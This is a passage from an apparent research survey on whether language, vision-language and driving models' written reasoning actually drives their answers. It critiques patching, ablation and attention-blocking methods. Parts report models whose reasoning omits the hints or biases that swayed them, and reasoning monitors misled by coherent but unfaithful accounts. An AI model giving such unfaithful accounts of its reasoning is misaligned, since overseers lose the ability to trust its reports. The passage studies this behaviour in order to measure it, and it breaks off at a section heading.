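The last condition is a necessary control. Forcing a model to use attention patterns from a different problem might increase the rate of edited sums simply by disrupting the model's other ways of finding the right answer. Patterns from edited texts also come from different problems, so they should cause similar disruption, but they slightly lowered the rate. The 58.6-point difference between the two frozen conditions must therefore come from a difference between the patterns. This is good evidence that the model's attention shifts when a number has been edited, and that the shift weakens the number's effect.

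The 73.3% does not measure the model's normal reliance on the text, because an edited number never occurs naturally with attention from an unedited text. Freezing attention can also do damage. At Final 1, the edited sum was less common with either kind of frozen pattern than with free attention. Kang and colleagues suggest that the damage affected the original answer less because it had more sources.

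They also looked for a signal that marks a number as suspect. Subtracting a direction that earlier research had linked to backtracking raised the rate of edited sums from 21.1% to 56.6%, while subtracting random directions had no meaningful effect. But the backtracking direction was barely similar to the average difference between hidden states in edited and unedited runs. Subtracting it may just make the model less likely to question anything, and the researchers consider the result inconclusive.

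A shift in attention does not imply that the model can report an edit, so saying that it "noticed" the edit is only a convenient shorthand. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked reasoning models whether someone had altered their text. The models' accuracy was very modest, and they detected changes to other models' reasoning about as well as changes to their own. Models also tend to answer yes to such questions, as *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) points out. Asking a model about an edit therefore cannot rule out that the model responded to it.

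### Two explanations for a null result

If editing the chain of thought leaves the answer unchanged, the original text may not have affected the answer, or the model may have compensated for the edit by relying on something else. Making the model answer immediately does not prevent this, because the compensation happens while the model computes its next token.

This weakens some of the earlier evidence for bypass. In Somov and colleagues' test, for example, Qwen3-235B rarely followed an edited record of a program's steps. It is still unknown whether the model also ignores a record that does not conflict with the program.

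The edit does not change the model's weights, so in one sense it does not change the model's procedure. A fixed rule such as "use the written number if its copies agree, otherwise return to the original question" would produce much of what Kang and colleagues found. A test that always makes the copies disagree will show only the return to the original question, not the use of the written number.

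### Self-repair

Researchers face a similar difficulty when they *ablate* a component of a model, which means replacing its output, for example with zeros or with its output on an unrelated input. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and some feed-forward layers that normally lower the answer's score lowered it less. For middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss. The researchers warn that a small effect from ablation does not show that a component is unimportant.

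In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same tendency, known as *self-repair*, when they ablated single attention heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalization, which rescales the hidden state before the model computes its probabilities. Ablating a head tends to make the hidden state smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains.

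More recent work questions whether models have backups that switch on when a component is removed. Suppose one component adds 10 points to an answer's score, and a later one always subtracts 40% of whatever the first contributes, leaving a net gain of 6. Ablating the first component then lowers the score by 6 instead of 10. This looks like a repair of 4 points, but the second component has followed the same rule throughout.

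Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the signal from these neurons, the researchers varied its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for the opposite verdict). They then measured the contribution E of later components and fitted

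E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal and γ is the strength of the response to it. A backup that switched on only after a loss would produce a bend in the graph. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these worked against the main signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. The study covers one simple task and components chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth, so genuine backups may exist elsewhere. But it shows why a single deletion cannot distinguish a backup from a standing counterweight.

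### Dormant pathways

A patch can also cause the opposite error, by making a part of the model look important when it normally has no effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first number varies with the input but cannot affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is *dormant*. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

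Suppose a researcher runs the model on input 1 and patches in one component of the hidden state from a run with input 5, the component along a direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to carry the input, but h₃, which actually carries it, is still 1. The output changed because the patch turned part of the difference in h₁ between the two runs into activation of h₂.

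Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave some milk to", where the answer is Mary. They patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders, which should push the model toward the wrong name. Replacing the whole output of one feed-forward network's hidden units made the model's preference for the right name 8% stronger. Replacing only a single direction in that output, which they had trained to push the model toward the wrong name, made the preference 46.7% weaker.

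In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. One of the original tests removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and checks whether the patch still works. In the tiny network, even h₃ fails this test, keeping only 20% of its effect. Wu and colleagues also note that the patches in GPT-2's feed-forward layers changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider too few to count as a finding. Both points are fair, but the contrast between the direction and the whole layer does not depend on the disputed test.

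Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn that contrast into a general check. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching separate parts of a hidden state add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect, and training a patch to have a large effect favors such parts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained for a large effect changed the model's judgment of movie reviews three times as much as replacing the entire final hidden state did. Training patches to match the effect of the whole state removed most of the excess. The check still misses the misleading direction in the tiny network, because replacing all three hidden numbers also changes the output from 1 to 5.

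For reasoning text, self-repair can hide a real effect of the hidden states at the reasoning positions, while a dormant pathway can make the answer appear to depend on those states when it normally does not.

### Hidden states outside their normal range

Dormant pathways are one result of a more general problem, which is that patching can create hidden states the model never produces on its own. This can happen when a patch combines parts of hidden states from two runs. Each part occurs naturally, but the combination may not, just as a height of 195 centimeters and a weight of 45 kilograms both occur among healthy adults but hardly ever in the same person. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods, including sparse autoencoders, produced hidden states outside the natural distribution.

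Sometimes this is harmless, because the difference doesn't affect later layers. In other cases it activates units that are inactive on ordinary inputs. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a small network assigns an input to class A if its score is above zero, and otherwise to class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B input raises its score from 0 to 0.5. The whole increase comes from a unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class, so the result doesn't confirm that the network uses this difference to tell the classes apart.

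An altered hidden state may also have no visible effect in one context but change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend repeating interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far the hidden states depart from natural ones. They also penalized these departures when training patches on a language model, which brought the hidden states closer to natural ones without lowering the patches' accuracy. They acknowledge that smaller departures reduce but do not eliminate the risk of activating hidden pathways.

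### How common the problem may be, and how to reduce it

Kang and colleagues studied one easy task, and the model could probably find the right answer without the text. It would be less able to do so on a harder problem. The researchers suspect that the effect would persist on hard problems because each step is still easy, but they did not test this. Each intermediate sum also appears twice in their standardized texts, as it often does in the model's own reasoning. Text with less repetition would give the model fewer chances to detect an edit.

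Results were less mixed with two other prompts and with a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, where most steps followed the edits either nearly always or nearly never. The researchers found a similar pattern across layers for one step under one of those prompts, so the effect is not limited to one format, but how often it occurs in ordinary reasoning is unknown.

The simplest precaution is to change every copy of an edited number and everything that follows from it. Another is to have the model regenerate text instead of pasting text in. *Steering models by editing their chain of thought* contrasts these two approaches, and the resampling method of Macar and colleagues uses regeneration. Varying the size of an edit, as Ahmad and colleagues did with hidden signals, could reveal whether the model uses small changes but rejects large ones.

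Combining tests that tend to fail in different ways also helps. If a whole-state patch in the middle layers changes the answer but a text edit doesn't, the model may be responding to the edit, and frozen attention with a matched control can test this. If only a specially trained patch changes the answer, a dormant pathway is a serious possibility. The text is more likely to be idle if the answer stays the same under both consistent edits and whole-state patches across the middle layers.

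## Evidence from models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question as input. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns them into vectors called *image tokens*, which most models place before the tokens of the question. Every later position, including each word of the reasoning text, can attend to the image tokens.

Suppose a picture shows seven shapes and the question is how many of them are blue. The image V can influence the answer Y by three routes:

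- Through the reasoning text (V → C → Y). The model writes down the color of each shape and counts the ones it has called blue.
- Through direct attention (V → Y). The position that produces the answer attends to the image tokens and does not need the written colors.
- Through hidden states that have already absorbed the image (V → H → Y). The question's positions picked up the colors when the model first processed the input, and the answer position gets them from there.

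The hidden states at positions in the reasoning text can also hold such information. For example, the hidden state at an uninformative word like "let" may encode the color of every shape.

To separate the last two routes, direct attention and absorbed information, a researcher has to block attention between particular positions. Swapping texts between two pictures would not separate them, because changing the picture while keeping the text changes the image tokens and every hidden state computed from them. The natural direct effect therefore combines both routes.

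Bypass is harder to detect in models that answer questions about images than in text-only models. The model may take the answer directly from the image and ignore its own chain of thought. It may also guess from the question alone and write a description of the image that has no effect on the guess. The description can be accurate in both cases, so checking it against the image doesn't show whether the answer depended on it.

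Experiments are also harder to interpret. If a researcher hides the picture just before the model answers and the answer stays the same, the model may have used its written reasoning or hidden states that already contained information from the picture. If the researcher edits the reasoning instead, the model computes new hidden states for the edited text while it still has access to the picture, and these can supply a detail that the edit removed, such as a color.

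### Where the image information travels

Good evidence supports the route through absorbed information. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found that models store information about the whole picture in the hidden states at the question's positions. The models could still write surprisingly detailed descriptions from these states alone, without direct access to the image tokens.

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) measures how much of the difference between two pictures reaches a model's verdict on safety. Blocking the final token from all image tokens, in every layer at once, left at least 92% of the difference in place, while blocking the text after the image from the image tokens left only 24% to 56%. So most of the influence reached the final token through hidden states at text positions rather than directly from the image tokens. The paper notes that earlier work on object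 recognition found a different result, which suggests that the route depends on the task.

*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that during long reasoning, attention to the image peaks near the start and then drops quickly, while attention to the model's own text rises. Smaller models may behave differently. In *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), they attended to the image only occasionally while reasoning, but sharply when they gave the answer. One would expect this if they took the answer directly from the image.

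Attention weights alone cannot show why a model attends little to an image. The model may no longer need the image, or it may need the image and be failing to use it.

### The Visual Access Sweep

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Access Boundaries in Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, therefore blocked the attention and measured the effect on accuracy. In their Visual Access Sweep, a generated token can attend to the image tokens only if it is among the first t tokens of the response, and only in the first ℓ layers. The researchers set all other attention weights from generated tokens to image tokens to zero. The question tokens keep their access to the image, and image information already in the hidden states remains. The Visual Access Boundary is the smallest region of access that keeps accuracy within five percentage points of normal.

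The pictures were artificial scenes with six or seven objects, and the questions asked how many had a certain color, shape, size, position or angle. For counting colors, generated tokens needed access up to these layers:

| Model (number of layers) | Direct answer | With reasoning, to match direct accuracy | With reasoning, to keep its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (36) | 25 | 33 | 34 |
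| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28) | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (64) | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| InternVL3-8B (28) | 20 | never matched | 26 |
| InternVL3-14B (48) | 36 | 34 | 36 |
| InternVL3-38B (64) | 45 | 46 | 44 |

Responses with reasoning were roughly 50 times as long as direct answers, but in the larger models the layer boundary hardly moved when the target was the accuracy of a direct answer. Osaka and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps by extending the computation on information the model already has, rather than mainly by letting the model look at the picture for longer.

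This conclusion has little support for the smallest models, because a boundary at layer 34 of 36 means that nearly the whole network needed access to the picture. The layer boundary is also weak evidence of when during the reasoning a model needs the picture. The clearest evidence on timing comes from 100 yes-or-no questions about real photographs, where Qwen2.5-VL-32B needed the picture only for about the first 32 tokens of its reasoning, in the first 28 layers. But its accuracy on those questions was 80% with reasoning and 84% without, so the reasoning text did not help.

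#### Before and after the text states the facts

A revised version of the paper, *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, bases the timing of the block on what the model has already written. In one task, the model first writes which quarter of the picture contains the only red triangle. It then has to count the blue objects in that quarter, which depends on the colors of two other objects. Blocking the image just before the model wrote the first of those colors lowered accuracy by 16.7 points, but blocking it once the text contained enough to work out the answer did not lower accuracy.

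When the researchers repeated this and also blocked the second question's positions from accessing the image, the losses were 29.0 points before and 1.4 points after. The larger early loss suggests that hidden states at the question had been supplying part of the missing information.

Another comparison strengthens this evidence. The researchers took the first 64 tokens of a response and ran the model on them twice, once with the question able to attend to the image and once without. They then blocked the image from token 65 onward. The block did more damage when the question had lacked access, even though the visible text was identical, so the hidden states must have contained information about the image that was not in the text. In InternVL3-14B, however, a similar difference appeared only at the start of the response.

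They also replaced the stored image information with information from a recolored picture that had a different correct count. This isolates the effect of direct attention to the image, because the hidden states at text positions still came from the original picture. The replacement moved the model's answers toward the new count only when it was made before the model had written the colors. Recoloring an object elsewhere in the scene, which left the count unchanged, lowered performance by only 1.2 points, so disruption is unlikely to explain the shift.

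These results fit a model that looks up the colors, writes them down and then counts from what it wrote. But the model's hidden states may already encode a number by the time of the later block, and Osaka and colleagues accept that their comparison does not establish that writing the colors has an effect. Changing "blue" to "red" in the written text would test this more directly.

The two versions are hard to reconcile on direct answers. In the first, accuracy on colors fell from 80% to 35% when generated tokens lost access after layer 36. In the revision, direct answers got worse when the question's positions lost access, but only slightly worse when later positions did. The revised account agrees better with Kaduri and colleagues, and it makes the direct-answer column in the table uncertain.

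#### Information the model cannot put into words

Reasoning helped with counting only when the model could name the relevant property. Qwen2.5-VL models gained little from reasoning about angles and sizes, which they often named wrongly. When the researchers gave the 3-billion-parameter model the properties as text instead of a picture, reasoning improved its counting for all five properties. A simple classifier could recover the difficult properties from the 32-billion-parameter model's hidden states much more accurately than the model could name them.

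So an image can leave information in H that never becomes available to C. If that information influences an answer, the reasoning text may omit it because the model cannot express it.

*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) removed image tokens entirely, at different points in generation and at different layers. Removing up to 59% of the tokens in the full input during generation caused only a very small drop in performance. For removal across all layers, the figure was 11%. Like the sweep, this shows that models can do without the image late in their reasoning, but it cannot show whether the words or the hidden states have taken its place.

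### What the reasoning text reveals about the image

Reasoning text can make an answer look more visual than it is. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, compared how much four models with 7 billion parameters relied on the picture when they answered and when they explained. They used Shapley values, which measure a token's contribution as the average change in the model's prediction when the token is added to various subsets of the others. With Φ for the sum of these contributions, ignoring their signs,

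share of text = Φ(X) / (Φ(X) + Φ(V))

On VQA, a set of questions about photographs, text accounted for 85% to 97% of the contributions to the answer. A model can do well while relying mostly on text because, for example, "two" is often the right answer to questions that begin with "how many". When the models wrote explanations, the share of text was 1 to 30 percentage points lower. The drop was larger for reasoning written before the answer than for explanations written after it.

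Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model that made little use of the picture when answering would rely on it when explaining. The answer may have come mostly from the question, while the explanation was a fresh description of the scene. But describing a scene naturally takes more visual detail than giving a one-word answer, and a picture with a 10% share can still determine whether the answer is yes or no. The shares also do not distinguish between the three routes. The newest of the four models dates from August 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

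They also ran the usual text-edit tests, and on questions with free-form answers the scores were either 0% or 100%. Part of the problem is that it is hard to tell when an answer has changed. One model located a horse "on the sidewalk" before an edit and at a "city intersection" after it, but both answers may describe the same place.

#### Biases in the text and in the picture

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, extended hint tests to pictures. They used 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph is closer to the camera, with a colored box around each object. For every question they made one version in which a bias pointed to the right answer and another in which it pointed to the wrong one. The size of the bias is the accuracy gap,

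gap = accuracy when the bias helps − accuracy when it misleads

and they analyzed only statistically significant gaps.

| Biases in the text | Biases in the picture |
|---|---|
| A hint that gives an answer | A hint written on the image |
| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| The order of the options | The left-right position of the objects |

GPT-4.1 sorted the reasoning texts into three classes: *relied* if the text gave the bias as a reason, *discarded* if it mentioned the bias but set it aside, and *unmentioned* otherwise. Only texts classed as *relied* counted as faithful.

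Ordinary models and models trained to imitate reasoning effectively never acknowledged relying on a bias, however large the gap. Models trained by reinforcement learning, such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, acknowledged biases much more often. They acknowledged biases in the picture less often than biases in the text, and were more likely to acknowledge a bias when it conflicted with the right answer. OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, so its rates may differ from those for its full reasoning.

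Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention explicit cues more often because relying on them seems reasonable. The results on naming properties suggest another reason why models mention some image biases less. The thickness of a box, for example, may affect the hidden states without being represented in a form that the model can put into words.

Many of the biased texts argued for one answer and then gave another. In one, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, and then that the refrigerator was "indeed closer". The researchers call such texts inconsistent and suggest using them as a warning sign. They are also fairly good evidence of bypass, since the answer doesn't follow from the argument. But the model could still have copied its final answer from the last sentence of the text, so the break may lie between the argument and that sentence.

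The researchers chose not to edit the reasoning texts, partly because a hidden variable could influence both the text and the answer. Counting mentions of the hint avoids unnatural text but, like any hint test, does not measure the routes of influence.

#### Hints that contradict the picture

Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, tested models on conflicting text and images. They used MathVerse benchmark problems in which the whole math problem, including the question, is printed in the picture. They then added a hint for a wrong answer to the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. Because the correct answer could come only from the image, any influence toward the hinted answer had to come from the text. They kept problems that a model normally solved more than half the time and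 sampled ten responses with and without the hint to estimate the hint's total effect.

Most hints had a clear effect on all four models in this test, and a professor's opinion had more effect than a user's. The exception was a line of debugging output that implied which answer would earn a reward. For most models, it worked in fewer than 10% of cases.

A separate model then read the reasoning text. In one task, it was told that there might have been a hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the reasoning. In the other, it was not told about hints and judged whether the answer relied mainly on text or on the image.

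The second task worked better for models without special training in reasoning, because their short texts rarely mentioned the hint but often contradicted the picture. The first task worked better for models trained to reason. Their texts often mentioned the hint, but as part of long, coherent accounts that a reader unaware of the hint could mistake for an analysis of the diagram. This is a practical problem because in ordinary use nobody knows in advance which cue to look for. A different monitor, InternVL3-38B, did about as well as the original on the first task and worse on the second. In a limited check, GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same as the original monitor on the second task.

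Writing the hint in the picture instead of the prompt usually made little difference to its effect or to how easily the monitor detected it. This suggests that models omit image biases from their explanations mainly because those biases tend to be subtle, and less because they are visual. Subtle hints may have a stronger effect in a picture, since the debugging line had a measurable effect there.

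### Whether the text changes the answer

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also added "Answer:" after each step of 18 models' reasoning and recorded the probability of each option. The model's final answer was often the most probable option before the reasoning began or within its first few steps, and later steps mostly increased its probability.

The researchers plotted cases with right answers separately from cases with wrong ones. The two curves have to diverge by the end, so only early separation is informative, and that may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. Cutting the reasoning short gives better evidence. On MathVerse, accuracy rose steadily with the amount of reasoning for models trained to reason but changed little for the others. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, most models did well with almost no reasoning.

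Their measure of correction, *net gain*, is the share of wrong first answers that reasoning corrects minus the share of right first answers that it makes wrong. If reasoning corrects 30 of 100 wrong answers and makes 10 of 200 right answers wrong, the net gain is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Qwen3-VL models trained to reason had their largest net gains when the problem was mostly in text, and the gains shrank as more of the problem moved into the image. Models without this training had smaller gains, which were largest when the whole problem was in the image.

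These comparisons partly reflect accuracy. If final answers were unrelated to first answers and correct with probability a, the net gain would be a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, so any change that raised final accuracy would also raise the net gain.

#### Hidden imagination and written imagination

Some models reason about pictures without words. The model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, and developers train these states to represent useful visual details, such as an enlarged part of the picture. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether these hidden states mediate between the input and the answer.

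The first experiment varied the input. Across 100 examples from different tasks, the hidden visual tokens at a given step were very similar whatever the picture and question, and they became more alike as the reasoning went on. In one model they were nearly identical by the second step. The arrow from V to these tokens is therefore weak.

Next they replaced every hidden visual token in a model called Monet with the same fixed vector. Its scores on three tests of fine visual detail, V\*, HR-Bench 4K and MME-RealWorld-Lite, changed by +0.5, −1.0 and −0.7 points. In another model, Mirage, even replacing the tokens with random noise had a negligible effect. Scores dropped dramatically only when they set the tokens close to zero in one version of Mirage, which made the model repeat itself. That looks like damage from an unnatural hidden state rather than a loss of information.

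Monet also answered 30 new questions about the same regions of the pictures. It got 76.67% right with the original image, but with only the hidden tokens it did worse than guessing from the question's text.

Li and colleagues then trained a model, CapImagine, to write its imagination out. Where the training examples had contained an enlarged or marked-up image, they substituted a description of what that image showed. To test the effect of this text, they had CapImagine answer a question, removed the answer, and used another model to rewrite the descriptions so that they led to a wrong conclusion. CapImagine then finished the response. The scores in percent were:

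| Model | V\* | HR-Bench 4K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting point for the others | 76.4 | 68.0 |
| Monet | 83.3 | 71.0 |
| CapImagine trained with a placeholder instead of descriptions | 82.7 | 74.1 |
| CapImagine | 85.9 | 74.1 |
| CapImagine with rewritten descriptions | 22.5 | 24.0 |

The rewriting lowered accuracy by 63.4 and 50.1 points, to below chance. This shows that the text can control the answer even when the picture is still available.

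The comparison with hidden tokens is imperfect because Monet received tokens with no information in them, while CapImagine received text designed to mislead it. A model can still answer from the image when its intermediate steps are uninformative, but it will be wrong if it follows misleading ones. A fairer comparison would replace the descriptions with uninformative text, or replace the hidden tokens with ones that favor a wrong answer.

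The version trained with a placeholder gives some idea of how uninformative text would affect the model. Without the descriptions, accuracy was 3.2 points lower on V\* and no lower on HR-Bench 4K. This version was trained separately, so the comparison also includes effects of training. Still, the descriptions seem able to override the picture on questions where the model hardly needs them. The evidence for the finding about hidden tokens is stronger, since several kinds of replacement and the similarity across inputs all support it.

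#### Swapping the order of answer and rationale

In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision–Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, a study from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), Liang, Rippe and colleagues asked a model for an answer and a short rationale in one response. Their intervention changed only which came first. One task was e-SNLI-VE, where a model must say whether a picture entails a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the percentage of cases in which both orders gave the same answer.

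| Label | Qwen-VL, rationale first | Qwen-VL, answer first | Same answer | LLaVA, rationale first | LLaVA, answer first | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 81.3 | 81.7 | 83.9 | 63.3 | 67.2 | 88.3 |
| Neutral | 55.1 | 54.1 | 70.3 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 69.0 |
| Contradiction | 79.2 | 52.1 | 58.1 | 62.4 | 75.6 | 63.5 |
| Contradiction, after training on rationales | 87.4 | 88.4 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 86.4 | 92.4 |

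Liang and colleagues reason that the order should matter little if explanations reflect the process behind an answer. They take large differences as a sign that explanations are "not causally grounded" in the decision.

This inference is nearly backward. A rationale can affect the answer only if the model writes the rationale first, so the difference between the two orders estimates the effect of writing a rationale before answering. Qwen-VL's gain of 27.1 points on contradictions is evidence that its rationales affected its answers there, and LLaVA's loss of 13.2 points may mean that its rationales led it to wrong answers. If the order had made no difference, the rationales might have had no influence.

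Their argument does support a narrower claim. If the model gives different answers in the two orders, it did not reach both in the same way, so a rationale from one order may poorly explain the answer from the other.

High agreement can also occur without any reasoning. On Winoground, which tests whether a model can match captions to very similar images, LLaVA nearly always chose the first of two images. It was right about 95% of the time when the first image was correct and 0.8% of the time when the second was. Its answers in the two orders agreed in 94.6% and 98.7% of these cases, respectively.

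The rise in agreement after training is ambiguous for the same reason. The researchers trained the models on both orders with the same correct answers, and for e-SNLI-VE they gave Qwen-VL the correct answer before it wrote each rationale. The models may have learned to explain better, but they may also have learned to find the answer without the rationale, and more accurate answers will agree more often either way.

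Formatting may also have caused some of the differences. The researchers' software more often had trouble reading responses that put the rationale first, which could have contributed to LLaVA's lower score. Reading errors are unlikely to explain Qwen-VL's result on contradictions, because they would have lowered the score that turned out higher. The order also changes how many tokens the model writes before it answers, so a control with filler text in place of the rationale would help show how much of the gain comes from the rationale's content.

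#### One word in a chest X-ray report

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Endogenous Reasoning*, describe a case in which a tiny change to the text seems to alter how a model uses the image. They trained Qwen2.5-VL on chest X-rays and reports, using a method that teaches a model to prefer some responses over others. In the reasoning about one X-ray, they changed "lung opacity" to "opacity", which had a similar probability at that point and meant almost the same thing. The model then reached opposite conclusions about pneumonia, a collapsed lung area (atelectasis) and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly).

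The researchers also plotted the model's attention to the 256 image tokens as it wrote. With the original wording, the model attended strongly to relevant parts of the lungs when it described the location. With the new wording, it attended only to isolated spots, and it stopped attending to the critical regions when it wrote about pneumonia.

The X-ray stayed the same, so this is an intervention on the text. It indicates that a single word in C can change both later attention to V and the answer. But if the model sampled its words at random, two runs with the same wording might also have differed, and one pair of runs cannot rule that out. The case also does not show that the change in attention caused the change in diagnosis, because the altered word could be a common cause of both.

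A single example also cannot show how often this happens. Yang and colleagues call the case representative, but they presumably chose it because the effect was striking. To estimate the rate, a researcher would make the same substitution in many reports and compare how often the diagnosis reverses with how often it reverses when the model is rerun on the original wording. The researcher could then freeze attention in its original pattern, as Kang and colleagues did for sums, to test whether the diagnoses change because the model attends to different parts of the X-ray.

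## Evidence from models that drive

A driving VLA usually receives camera images, V, along with the car's current speed, its positions over the past few seconds and often a navigation instruction such as "turn left". Many models take the non-image inputs as text, so they count here as part of the text input, X. The model writes its reasoning, C, and then outputs a path, Y, which is a list of points for the car to reach over the next few seconds.

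In most designs, the inputs can affect the planned path directly, without going through the reasoning text. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, for example, a separate network called an action expert produces the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that this network attends to the stored results for the images, past motion and prompt as well as for the reasoning text.

Speed and past path give a model a strong shortcut for predicting a car's future path. A car moving at 15 meters per second will cover about 45 meters in the next three seconds unless it brakes or accelerates, so extending its past path forward is often nearly right. In recordings of human drivers, the past path also reflects what the driver has seen. If the driver began to brake for a pedestrian half a second ago, the car is already slowing. A model could then predict further braking from X and describe the pedestrian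 from V. Its text and path would agree, although the text had no effect on the path.

### Training with and without reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built the DriveMind dataset to test whether models take this shortcut. It contains about 50,000 recorded scenes with images, "textual priors" (speed, past path and navigation goal), written reasoning and the human driver's actual path. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning with the driver's future path in its prompt, so the training texts explain a known outcome.

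The researchers trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, leaving out different parts of the data. The open-loop score compares the predicted path with the human driver's. In the closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the model's predictions. The scores at three seconds were:

| Reasoning text | Images | Textual priors | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | All | 92.56 | 92.38 |
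| No | Yes | All | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No | No | All | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Yes | Yes | All but past path | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Yes | Yes | Navigation only | 57.70 | 81.32 |
| Yes | Yes | None | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The model in the third row received no images of the road, yet it did as well as the one with images and reasoning. Song and colleagues propose that the reasoning is a byproduct of training and does not mediate between the inputs and the planned path, which they call the *Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis*.

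Each row is a separately trained model, so the table shows what a model can learn to do without, but not what the model in the first row uses. That model could have learned to rely on its text and reached the same score as a model that learned to extend the past path.

The low scores without priors are also weak evidence that the text doesn't influence the path. The images appear to show a single moment, which isn't enough to tell how fast the car is moving. Without the priors, the predicted position after three seconds was on average 4.60 meters from the driver's, compared with 1.02 meters with them. The task clearly requires the speed, but the text could still influence the path when the speed is known.

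Further reinforcement learning did not help the model in the first row, whose open-loop score slipped to 92.25. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the disconnect is deeply rooted. But the training rewarded only the accuracy of the path and the format of the response, so it did not specifically encourage the model to follow what it wrote.

### Tests on one trained model

Song and colleagues also tested mediation more directly by changing the inputs and reasoning of models they had already trained. They replaced the decision in the reasoning of the model from the first row of the table with an incompatible one from another scene. The open-loop score barely changed, from 92.56 to 92.39. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene gave 92.36.

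These scores compare each path with the human driver's, not with the model's path without the edit, so they could miss small changes. But if the car had stopped whenever the inserted decision was to stop, the score would have dropped much further. This test intervenes directly on the reasoning of a fixed model, although Manalu and colleagues describe the DriveMind study as lacking such an intervention.

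The attention analysis is less convincing. It measures how much attention the path's tokens gave to each part of the input in the version with reinforcement learning. In the final layer, 27.0% went to the priors, 19.4% to the reasoning and 1.8% to the images. Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected. But the reasoning received more attention than the priors in the shallow layers (17.1% against 11.5%) and the middle layers (21.1% against 17.9%), and attention does not establish a causal effect.

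In a third test, the researchers gave the same model a false sideways speed, equal to a fraction δ of its forward speed v. They measured how far the end of the path moved relative to how far the false speed would have carried the car in the time T:

relative change = (distance moved by the endpoint) / (δ × v × T)

At 10 meters per second, a δ of 0.1 would shift the car 3 meters sideways in three seconds. The model overreacted, with an average relative change of 2.17 at this setting. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model without the driving training, had a relative change of 1.35. So the path depends heavily on the stated speed, but the false speed could have affected it partly through the reasoning text.

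Mirroring the past path gives clearer evidence of a direct effect. The researchers flipped the path's sideways component, so that a car that had been drifting left appeared to have been drifting right. The planned maneuver changed direction too, but in every case they inspected by hand, the model still wrote correct reasons for the original maneuver and then output a path that contradicted them. The past path must have influenced the new path without going through the stated decision. This is the best support for the decoupling hypothesis, although a mirrored history conflicts with the images in a way that never happens on a real drive.

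### Editing the reasoning of four models

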